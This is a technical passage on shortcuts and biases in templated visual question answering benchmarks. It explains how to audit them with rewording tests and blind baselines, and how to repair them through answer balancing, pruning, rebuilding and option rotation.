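All three models lost about 40 points. The wording explains only part of the drop, because people also asked kinds of questions that the templates didn't include. For example, "what shape do the most objects have in common?" requires comparing objects across the whole scene. Tuning on 17,817 human questions recovered roughly half of the loss, but those questions came from the same source as the test questions, so the models may have learned which answers people's questions tend to have as well as how to understand them.

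Kim and colleagues then tried to answer the human questions without training on any of them. GPT-4, which received no image, broke each question into template questions and sent them to MDETR one at a time, up to a maximum of 20. For "Are the cyan balls the same size?", the template questions were whether there was a large cyan ball and then whether there was a small one. Accuracy rose from 59.9% with MDETR alone to 74.3%. MDETR could evidently detect much of what these questions required but could not relate it to people's wording.

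An experiment on 5% of the questions supports this. The combined system scored 75.8% when GPT-4 phrased its questions in CLEVR's format, but only about 36% when GPT-4 could phrase them freely. With CLEVR's format, wrong answers from MDETR caused about a quarter of the system's errors (roughly 6% of all questions). Almost half the errors occurred because GPT-4 failed to ask an important question or drew a conclusion too early.

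The evidence from chest X-rays is less clear. Kim and colleagues trained the OFA model on MIMIC-Diff-VQA, which has about 700,000 template questions generated from radiologists' reports. They tested it on the chest X-rays in VQA-RAD and SLAKE, whose questions came from clinical trainees and physicians. A language model graded OFA's answers to the open questions from 0 to 1.

| Model | VQA-RAD, closed questions | VQA-RAD, open questions | SLAKE, closed questions | SLAKE, open questions |
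|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFA | 59.5% | 0.095 | 69.4% | 0.097 |
| OFA questioned by GPT-4 | 67.5% | 0.302 | 73.9% | 0.425 |

The closed questions have only two or three possible answers, so 59.5% is not far above guessing. The low scores on open questions suggest that OFA could rarely use its training when doctors asked questions in their own words. But the images also came from a different source, and Kim and colleagues scored OFA on the template questions by text overlap instead of accuracy, so the size of the drop is unknown. The comparison has no score for GPT-4 without OFA, so some of the improvement may also come from GPT-4's medical knowledge.

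### Rewording tests on newer models

Recent studies reword questions without changing their meaning. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, had a language model write ten rewordings of each question. They called a question stable if a model gave the same answer to every version. On NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two images that have different answers, 67% of the questions were stable for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In one case, it answered "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and "no" to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

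The model answered 85% of the stable questions correctly, compared with 78.7% of all questions. This implies an accuracy of about 66% on the unstable questions.

The share of stable questions depends on the number of rewordings. If each of ten rewordings independently had a 4% chance of changing the answer, about a third of the questions would be unstable. In practice, changes cluster on certain questions. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tests eight rewordings of "What color is the {object}?" on images that conflict with what models expect. Across three models, an average of 93.9% of the answers to the reworded questions matched the original answer. If changes were independent, all eight answers would match the original for about 64% of the images, but they matched for 81.7%.

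Some models are sensitive to particular phrases. InternVL-26B answered according to the image only 55–57% of the time when the question began with "Can you tell me" or "Describe", but more than 76% of the time with the other wordings.

Accuracy can stay the same even when rewording changes a model's answers. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* reports that rewording had no measurable effect on the accuracy of four pathology systems but changed 8–23% of their answers. This can happen when as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore measures accuracy and consistency separately. On its rewording task, a LLaVA-1.5 model scored 36.18% for accuracy and 48.55% for consistency.

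These studies mostly test general-purpose models on questions that did not come from a template. They show how much instability to expect from rewording alone. The K2Q experiments on business documents found that a model tuned on one template can lose far more performance when the wording changes.

### How to run a rewording test

An auditor can run the test on a few hundred questions:

1. Draw a sample from every template, with no more than one question per image.
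2. Have people rewrite each question by hand without seeing any model's answers. They should keep the slot value, the answer type and the reference answer.
3. Ask other people to answer the questions with the images, so that each person sees only one version of a question. Remove a pair if people disagree about the new version or reach a different answer.
4. Run the model on both versions with the same format instruction and with random sampling turned off.
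5. Report accuracy on each version and the share of questions that get the same answer both times.

For OCR-VQA, "What type of book is this?" could become "Which genre does this book belong to?" "Is this something you'd read on holiday?" would be a poor replacement for the question of whether a book is a travel book, because it asks about something else.

Suppose an invented test of 400 questions gives these results:

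| | Right on new wording | Wrong on new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right on original wording | 260 | 60 |
| Wrong on original wording | 20 | 60 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. If the model gives the same wrong answer to both versions of 45 of the 60 questions it gets wrong twice, consistency is (260 + 45) / 400, or 76%. The uncertainty of the change depends mainly on the questions where only one version is right:

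standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

With b = 60, c = 20 and N = 400, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so the 10-point drop is much too large to be chance.

It could still be a sign that the new wording is harder. If people also do worse on the new version, the rewriting is probably at fault. A model that has not trained on the templates provides another check:

template effect = drop for the trained model − drop for the untrained model

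If rewording the questions lowers the trained model's score by 10 points and the untrained model's score from 62% to 60%, the template effect is 10 − 2 = 8 points. This comparison only works if the untrained model scores well above guessing on the original questions, because otherwise its score can't fall much. For OCR-VQA, it is also hard to find a model that certainly hasn't been trained on the dataset.

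A model may score lower on new wording because the wording is harder to learn or because it is unfamiliar. An auditor can separate these causes by tuning two copies of the model on the same images and answers, one with the original wording and the other with the new wording. If the second copy does as well on the new wording as the first does on the original, the new wording is not harder to learn, and any drop when the first copy is tested on it is due to unfamiliarity.

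OCR-VQA's own paraphrases are a poor choice for this test because many change the question's meaning. For example, one replaces "Medical Books" with "pharmaceutical book". A model may change its answer because it understood both questions, or keep it only because it learned how the dataset uses "pharmaceutical".

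## Repairing and redesigning templated question sets

A designer who finds a shortcut in a templated benchmark can generate better questions, delete the predictable ones or change how models answer. Anyone without the program and metadata used to generate the questions can still delete some of them but can't easily replace them.

### Matching "Yes" and "No" for each question

A benchmark can have as many "Yes" as "No" answers overall while individual questions still favor one answer, as with OCR-VQA's genres, so the answers have to be balanced for each question string. Zhang and colleagues tried to do this in *Yin and Yang* for the yes/no questions about cartoon scenes in the first VQA dataset.

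Crowd workers saw a scene with a question and were asked to alter the scene so that the answer changed. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. Workers had to change as little as possible, and the question still had to make sense afterwards. If the question was whether the woman is sitting on a couch, for example, they couldn't get a "no" by deleting the woman.

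The work was slow and incomplete. Zhang and colleagues asked for 17,760 altered scenes but got 15,623, because the remaining answers could not be changed using the clip-art library. When people answered the questions about the new scenes, they sometimes disagreed with the worker who had made the scene. In the finished test set, 20.48% of the questions still had no matching scene with the opposite answer, down from 92.65%.

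The balancing still removed nearly all the benefit of guessing from the question alone. A question-only network trained on the original questions scored 78.90% on the original test set and 65.98% on the balanced one, where always answering "no" scores 63.85%. After training on balanced questions, it scored 63.33%, while a model that also used the scenes scored 74.65%.

Zhang and colleagues also scored the scenes in pairs, giving credit only when a model answered correctly for both. A model that ignores the scenes gives the same answer twice and scores zero, but zero is a misleading baseline because tossing a coin for each scene would score about 25%. Their best model scored 34.73% after training on the balanced data and 9.84% after training on the original data.

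### Paired photographs in VQA v2

Workers can't rearrange a photograph as they can a cartoon. For VQA v2, people instead looked for a second photograph that resembled the first but had a different answer to the same question (Zou and Xie, 2021, *A Survey on VQA*). This extended the pairing from yes/no questions to all question types.

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), the paper that introduced VQA v2, compares the same model after training on unbalanced and balanced data, using pairs whose correct answers always differ. Training on balanced data raised the share of pairs with two correct answers from 13.5% to 17.7%, but the model still gave identical answers in 49.4% of pairs, down from 59.9%.

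Hudson and Manning report that 29% of the questions in VQA v2 were left unpaired. They also cite scores for models that never see the image, which answer 67% of yes/no questions and 27% of open ones correctly. Pairing is a weak remedy for open questions because it guarantees only that no single answer is right for more than half of the paired images. In the first VQA dataset, "2" was already right for only 39% of the questions beginning "How many", according to Zou and Xie. Every counting question could therefore be paired and "2" could still be a very common answer.

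### Smoothing the answers in GQA

Templated questions are much easier to balance than questions written by people. Most human-written questions occur only once or a few times, so a designer can hardly tell which answers usually go with them. A generator records the template and slot values of every question, so the designer can count the answers and discard surplus questions, knowing the program can always produce more. Hudson and Manning kept only 1.7 million of GQA's 22 million questions after balancing the answers, removing near-duplicates and adjusting the mix of question types.

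They gave each question a broad label, such as "colour", and a narrow one, such as "apple colour", then smoothed the answers within each broad group and afterwards within each narrow group. The program goes through a group's answers from the most to the least common. At each step, it compares the number of questions with the answers reached so far to the number with the remaining answers, and discards questions with the more common answers until the ratio is below a set limit. Limits on the ratio between neighbouring answers keep the answers in the same order of frequency.

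An invented group of 1,000 questions about the colour of apples shows the first step, with a limit of 1:

| Answer | Before | After the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 700 | 300 |
| Green | 200 | 200 |
| Yellow | 80 | 80 |
| Brown | 20 | 20 |
| Always answering "red" | 70% | 50% |
| Entropy | 1.23 bits | 1.58 bits |

The program discards 400 "red" questions so that red is no more common than the other colours combined. The next step would compare the combined total for red and green with that for yellow and brown, and might reduce the number of red and green questions.

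Balancing raised the entropy of GQA's answers by 72%. Giving the most common answer for each narrow group of questions then scored 31.31%, but a question-only network scored 41.07%, so smoothing single groups evidently left other patterns in the wording. On questions that ask a model to confirm something, such as "Is the apple red?", the network scored 65.78% and the most common answers scored 58.80%. Across all questions, the strongest model that Hudson and Manning tested with images scored 54.06%, and people scored 89.3%.

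Some of the remaining predictability is deliberate. Hudson and Manning wanted red to stay the most common colour for apples, as it is in the world, and they regard an educated guess as legitimate when a model has no better evidence. They therefore object to VQA-CP, which re-splits existing questions so that each question type has a different distribution of answers in training and testing. This needs no new annotation, but it can lower a model's score for having learned something true. Ideally, such knowledge would neither raise nor lower the score on a test of vision, and a flatter distribution comes closer to that than a reversed one.

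### Choosing what the "No" questions ask about

For a "Yes" question, the program only has to name something listed in the metadata. For a "No" question, it has to choose something absent, and that choice affects how hard the question is and how likely its label is to be wrong. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't there. POPE has three versions that differ only in how the absent object is chosen. The last column below gives invented examples for a photograph of a plate and a fork.

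| Version | Absent object named in the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any object that is not in the image | Aeroplane |
| Popular | One of the most common objects in the whole dataset | Person |
| Adversarial | An object that often appears together with those in the image | Knife |

POPE has since grown to cover three image collections. Each version has three "Yes" and three "No" questions about each of 500 images per collection, for 27,000 questions in all, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025).

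Questions about randomly chosen absent objects are easy, since a model that recognizes a dining table can rule out an aeroplane without searching for one. A question about a missing knife is a better test when the image shows a fork, because a model that associates knives with forks will answer "Yes". *H-POPE* (2024) extends the idea to attributes such as colour and takes some wrong attributes from other objects in the same image. If the plate is red and the cup is blue, for example, the question can be whether the cup is red, which a model cannot answer correctly just by detecting red somewhere in the image.

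All three versions have equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers overall, but not necessarily for each object. In the random version, common objects should have mostly "Yes" answers and rare objects mostly "No", as with the genres in OCR-VQA. In the popular version, the "No" questions name only the most common objects, so a question about a toaster should nearly always have the answer "Yes". Counting the answers for each object in the question files would test this. A text-only model trained on such questions could learn the pattern, but we wouldn't expect it in a model that has never seen POPE.

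The choice of metric can also hide guessing. On the popular version, the model mPLUG-Owl answered "Yes" to 98.63% of the questions. Its accuracy was 50.63%, but it scored 66.79 on F1, which combines the share of its "Yes" answers that were right with the share of present objects it found. Always answering "Yes" gives an F1 of 66.7 on any test split evenly between "Yes" and "No" answers, so F1 should be reported with accuracy or the share of "Yes" answers.

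Plausible wrong answers are more likely to turn out to be correct. Hudson and Manning chose plausible alternatives for GQA, for example asking whether a girl is eating ice cream when she is eating cake. They wrote a list by hand for each concept to exclude alternatives that were too similar, such as pink for orange. Because their scene descriptions didn't list every object, they also ran an object detector with a low threshold to confirm that an object was absent.

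### Rewriting OCR-VQA's genre questions

The generator for OCR-VQA could apply most of these rules without any new images. Mishra and colleagues used 32 genres, which form 496 pairs, few enough for one person to review by hand. The repair could go as follows:

1. List the pairs of genres that often overlap, such as law and politics, or history and biography. A book in one of them should never get a "No" question about the other.
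2. Copy the list of the books' true genres, shuffle it and give each book one entry as its wrong genre. Swap entries between books until no book has its own genre or an overlapping one.
3. Replace the misleading paraphrases. "Is this a pharmaceutical book?" becomes "Is this a medical book?", and "Is this a fitness book?" becomes "Is this book about health, fitness or dieting?"
4. Ask each question separately, or shuffle the order for each book.

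Swapping entries doesn't change how often each genre appears in the list, so every genre appears in exactly as many "No" questions as "Yes" questions. A text-only model's expected score is therefore at most 50%, compared with an estimated 53% to 63% on the current questions.

Someone without the generator could delete the surplus questions instead. Zou and Xie describe this method in DVQA, a set of over three million questions about bar charts. Its designers removed questions at random until "yes" and "no" answers were balanced for each question. If three quarters of OCR-VQA's books are in half of its genres and the generator drew the wrong genres evenly, the method would remove a quarter of the yes/no questions. It would remove "Yes" questions for common genres and "No" questions for rare ones.

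Asking "Is this a travel book or a cookbook?" would be more robust than asking a yes/no question about one genre. It only requires one genre to fit clearly better than the other, whereas a "No" requires a complete list of the book's genres. For each pair of genres, the designer would need to use both answers equally often and vary which genre comes first.

A model that always answers "Travel" to the open question, "What type of book is this?", would probably be right about one time in ten. Using equal numbers of books per genre would cut this to about 3% but would require discarding many books. Calculating accuracy for each genre and averaging the 32 results would lower that score equally without discarding any.

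Someone would have to check the covers to correct books filed under the wrong genre, because neither these changes nor more varied wording like K2Q's would fix those errors.

### Pruning the predictable questions

Many benchmarks can't be regenerated so easily, and their designers may prefer to remove the questions that a text-only model can predict. For this purpose Brown and colleagues propose Iterative Bias Pruning, which uses the question scores from their Test-set Stress-Test:

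1. Run the stress test on the remaining questions, with either the language model or the random forest.
2. Stop if the highest score is below a chosen threshold.
3. Otherwise remove a batch of the highest-scoring questions.
4. Repeat until the number removed reaches a chosen limit.

Rescoring the remaining questions after each removal matters because each removal changes which answers are common. Suppose 100 counting questions have the answer "2" in 60 cases, "3" in 25 and "4" in 15. If a filter scores them once and removes the 50 most predictable, all 50 come from the "2" group. That leaves 10, 25 and 15 questions, so always answering "3" is right half the time. If the filter instead removes one question at a time and rescores the rest, about 17, 18 and 15 remain, and the best fixed answer is right only 36% of the time.

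A smaller benchmark can produce different scores by accident, so Brown and colleagues compared each pruned set with random removal of the same share of questions. They measured the vision-blind gap of LLaVA-Video-7B after tuning it on questions from VSI-Bench's own generator:

| Version of VSI-Bench | Questions | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,130 | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 points |
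| Random removal of 54% | about 2,360 | – | – | 12.4 on average |
| Automated, answer formats ranked separately | 4,130 | – | – | 12.4 |
| Automated, same share of every question type | 2,360 | – | – | 14.1 |
| Automated, same counts per type as the hand-written filters | 2,362 | – | – | 14.5 and 14.7 (two runs) |
| Hand-written filters (VSI-Bench-Debiased) | 2,362 | 48.7% | 32.0% | 16.7 |

Brown and colleagues made VSI-Bench-Debiased, the version they released, by writing a filter for each question type instead of using the automated procedure. The filters used statistics of the answers, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category, and removed 2,768 questions. The gap widened by 4.3 points. Ten random removals varied with a standard deviation of only 0.6, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

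The automated procedure did about half as well when it worked within question types. When it ranked all the multiple-choice questions together and all the numerical ones together, removing 19.5% of the questions left the gap unchanged, even though the random forest's average score on the remaining questions had fallen considerably. A drop in the score used for pruning is therefore not enough to show that a model now depends more on the video.

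### What the narrower scores mean

The drop in the blind score from 44.7% to 32.0% is the clearest sign that the filters removed what the tuned model had learned from text. The filters relied on answer statistics rather than this model's mistakes, so the drop wasn't guaranteed. But the filters also leave an unusual sample. If they remove the objects closest to the average size for their category, the remaining beds and refrigerators are atypical, and a model that starts from the typical size will do worse than it would in ordinary rooms. This is a milder form of the problem that Hudson and Manning see in VQA-CP.

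The effect also varies a lot between models. The gap for Cambrian-S, a video model built for spatial reasoning, widened from 19.2 to 26.0 points, compared with an average of 19.4 after random removal. The gap for InternVL3-9B widened by 2.2 points. For the other four models it changed by less than one point, and for one of them it shrank. The two models with the largest changes started with the highest blind scores, as one would expect if they had learned the most from the text.

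A score on the pruned set is hard to interpret without a blind score, which is the model's score without video. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models scored 62.7 and 63.3 on VSI-Bench and 56.4 and 57.0 on the debiased version, and presents the 6.3-point drop as evidence of real spatial understanding. But LLaVA-Video-7B fell by 5.4 points before tuning and 8.4 points after it. The Ouroboros drop lies between these and could reflect harder questions, lost shortcuts or both. Running the two models without video would help separate these explanations.

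To check their method, Brown and colleagues also pruned MMMU, where their stress test had found little that a model could learn from the test set. Removing 100 questions changed LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range produced by 1,000 random removals. They call this a weak check because the same model's gap also barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased.

Pruning also changed the mix of questions:

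| Question type | Original | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative direction, medium | 378 | 54 | 85.7% |
| Relative direction, hard | 373 | 116 | 68.9% |
| Object size | 953 | 353 | 63.0% |
| Object counting | 565 | 251 | 55.6% |
| Room size | 288 | 200 | 30.6% |
| Relative direction, easy | 217 | 212 | 2.3% |

Easy direction questions now outnumber medium ones by almost four to one, so a model's total score can change even if its accuracy on each question type does not. With only 54 medium questions left, the standard error of a score on them can be nearly 7 points. Brown and colleagues therefore released the set for use alongside VSI-Bench rather than as a replacement.

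The stress test was not repeated on the pruned set, so nobody knows what new patterns the filters created. The filters may have removed objects of average size, leaving mostly large examples of one category and mostly small examples of another. A text-only model could learn those new typical sizes. Brown and colleagues recommend retesting any revised version before release, with all the questions about a scene in the same fold.

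In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, DatologyAI's team made a smaller version of DatBench by favouring questions that generally strong models answer correctly and weak models don't. For document questions, 40% of the set retained about 90% of the full set's ability to separate strong models from weak ones. Used alone, this method could favour questions with shortcuts, because stronger models are often better at guessing from text. The team reduced this risk by applying its blind filter first.

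### Rebuilding VSI-Bench from new annotations

*ReVSI* replaces VSI-Bench's questions, which takes more work than repairing them. Always answering "2" on the original counting questions scores 62%, although "2" is the right answer to only 53% of them. Partial credit for near misses probably explains the difference. VSI-Bench had excluded objects that occur only once because they seemed trivial, which made "2" the smallest possible answer. *ReVSI* brings back single objects of common kinds, such as nightstands, and adds questions about the combined number of two kinds of object.

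The other changes also target specific shortcuts. Questions about object size no longer include toilets and beds, whose sizes hardly vary, and they include more unusual examples of refrigerators and similar objects. Distance questions no longer cover distances under 1 metre, because objects that close often appear together in a single frame. New templates cover the farthest object as well as the nearest, and directions when facing away from an object.

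These changes required people to relabel objects and measure them with 3D tools in 381 scenes, and to check every question. The new version covers 5,365 objects with 504 labels, compared with 3,185 objects and 65 labels in VSI-Bench. *ReSTI* (2026), a similar repair of the video benchmark STI-Bench, begins by specifying what each question means and which annotations its answer comes from. This is a sensible first step for any templated set, because a program's designer and its data may define "room" differently, and running the program won't show the mismatch.

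On the rebuilt benchmark, the commercial models scored about the same or higher, while open-source models fell by up to 40%. Tuning on spatial data also improved scores less than it did on VSI-Bench. This would be expected if the tuned models had learned patterns specific to VSI-Bench, but the labels, scenes and templates all changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Because the new annotations identify which frames show each object, they also allowed a direct test that deleting questions from the old benchmark could not have provided. For some counting questions, the team removed every frame that showed the object, so the correct answer became zero. Several models still gave answers common for such rooms.

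### Free answers and rotated options

Changing the answer format can remove lucky guesses without changing the questions. The DatologyAI team removed the options from AI2D's questions on science diagrams and used a language model to judge whether each free-form answer meant the same as the reference. Average accuracy across 27 models still fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. The team says the strongest models lose less, but the best model on the multiple-choice version lost nearly 35 percentage points, close to the average of 37.

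Lucky guesses can explain only part of the drop. If models knew 40.53% of the answers and guessed at random among four options on the rest, they would score about 55% on the multiple-choice version. That accounts for 15 of the 37 points, and the other 22 may come from ruling out implausible options or recognizing an answer that a model couldn't produce. The 37-point drop doesn't measure how much the options inflated the scores, because some questions may also be unclear without their options and the judge may reject some acceptable answers.

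The team kept the answer options for questions that depend on them. In LogicVista, a set of visual puzzles, the options are pictures that might come next in a sequence. Some questions in MMBench and MME-RealWorld, two general benchmarks, don't make clear what kind of answer is expected without the options. Others ask about scenes too crowded for an exact count, and the options only test whether a model can tell tens from hundreds.

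For such questions, DatBench rotates the options through every position and gives credit only if the model is right each time. Random guessing on a four-option question then succeeds (1/4)⁴ of the time, or 0.4%, instead of 25%. A model that always picks the first option scores zero. However, a four-option question requires four times as many runs, and random guessing still succeeds 25% of the time on a two-option question.

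Reordering the options and asking for free-form answers help against lucky guesses and position bias, but they don't make the correct answers less predictable. A model that always picks the books in CV-Bench's depth questions will pick them in any position and name them in a free-form answer. Fixing this requires balancing the answers or writing new questions.

For OCR-VQA, letting models answer freely and having a judge grade the answers would help most on the genre question, where exact-match scoring marks other reasonable names for a genre wrong. The yes/no questions have no options to rotate, so a designer could instead pair each question with two covers, such as an Italian travel guide and an Italian cookbook, and give credit only when a model answers correctly for both.

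### What to report with a templated benchmark

Even a repaired benchmark needs to come with enough information for readers to judge its scores. The table lists five pieces of that information and what is known about each for OCR-VQA.

| Item | What to give | OCR-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Scores by template | Accuracy and number of questions for each template, or at least each question type | Accuracy by type from 2019, without the number of questions |
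| Guessing baseline | The most common answer for each template and slot value, chosen on separate data and scored by the benchmark's own rule | About 22% to 27%, estimated from previews |
| Blind score | Results without images, before and after training on similar questions, with the share of refusals | No published score |
| Distinct-question count | Different question strings, and different templates once the slots are masked | About 69 strings and 11 templates |
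| Label error rate | The share of wrong answers in a random sample that people have checked against the images | No random check; DatBench's filter removed 5.5% as wrong, ambiguous or unreadable |

The label check doesn't have to be large. If people check 400 random questions and find 5% wrong, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. The sample should be random, unlike DatBench's, which included only questions that every model got wrong.
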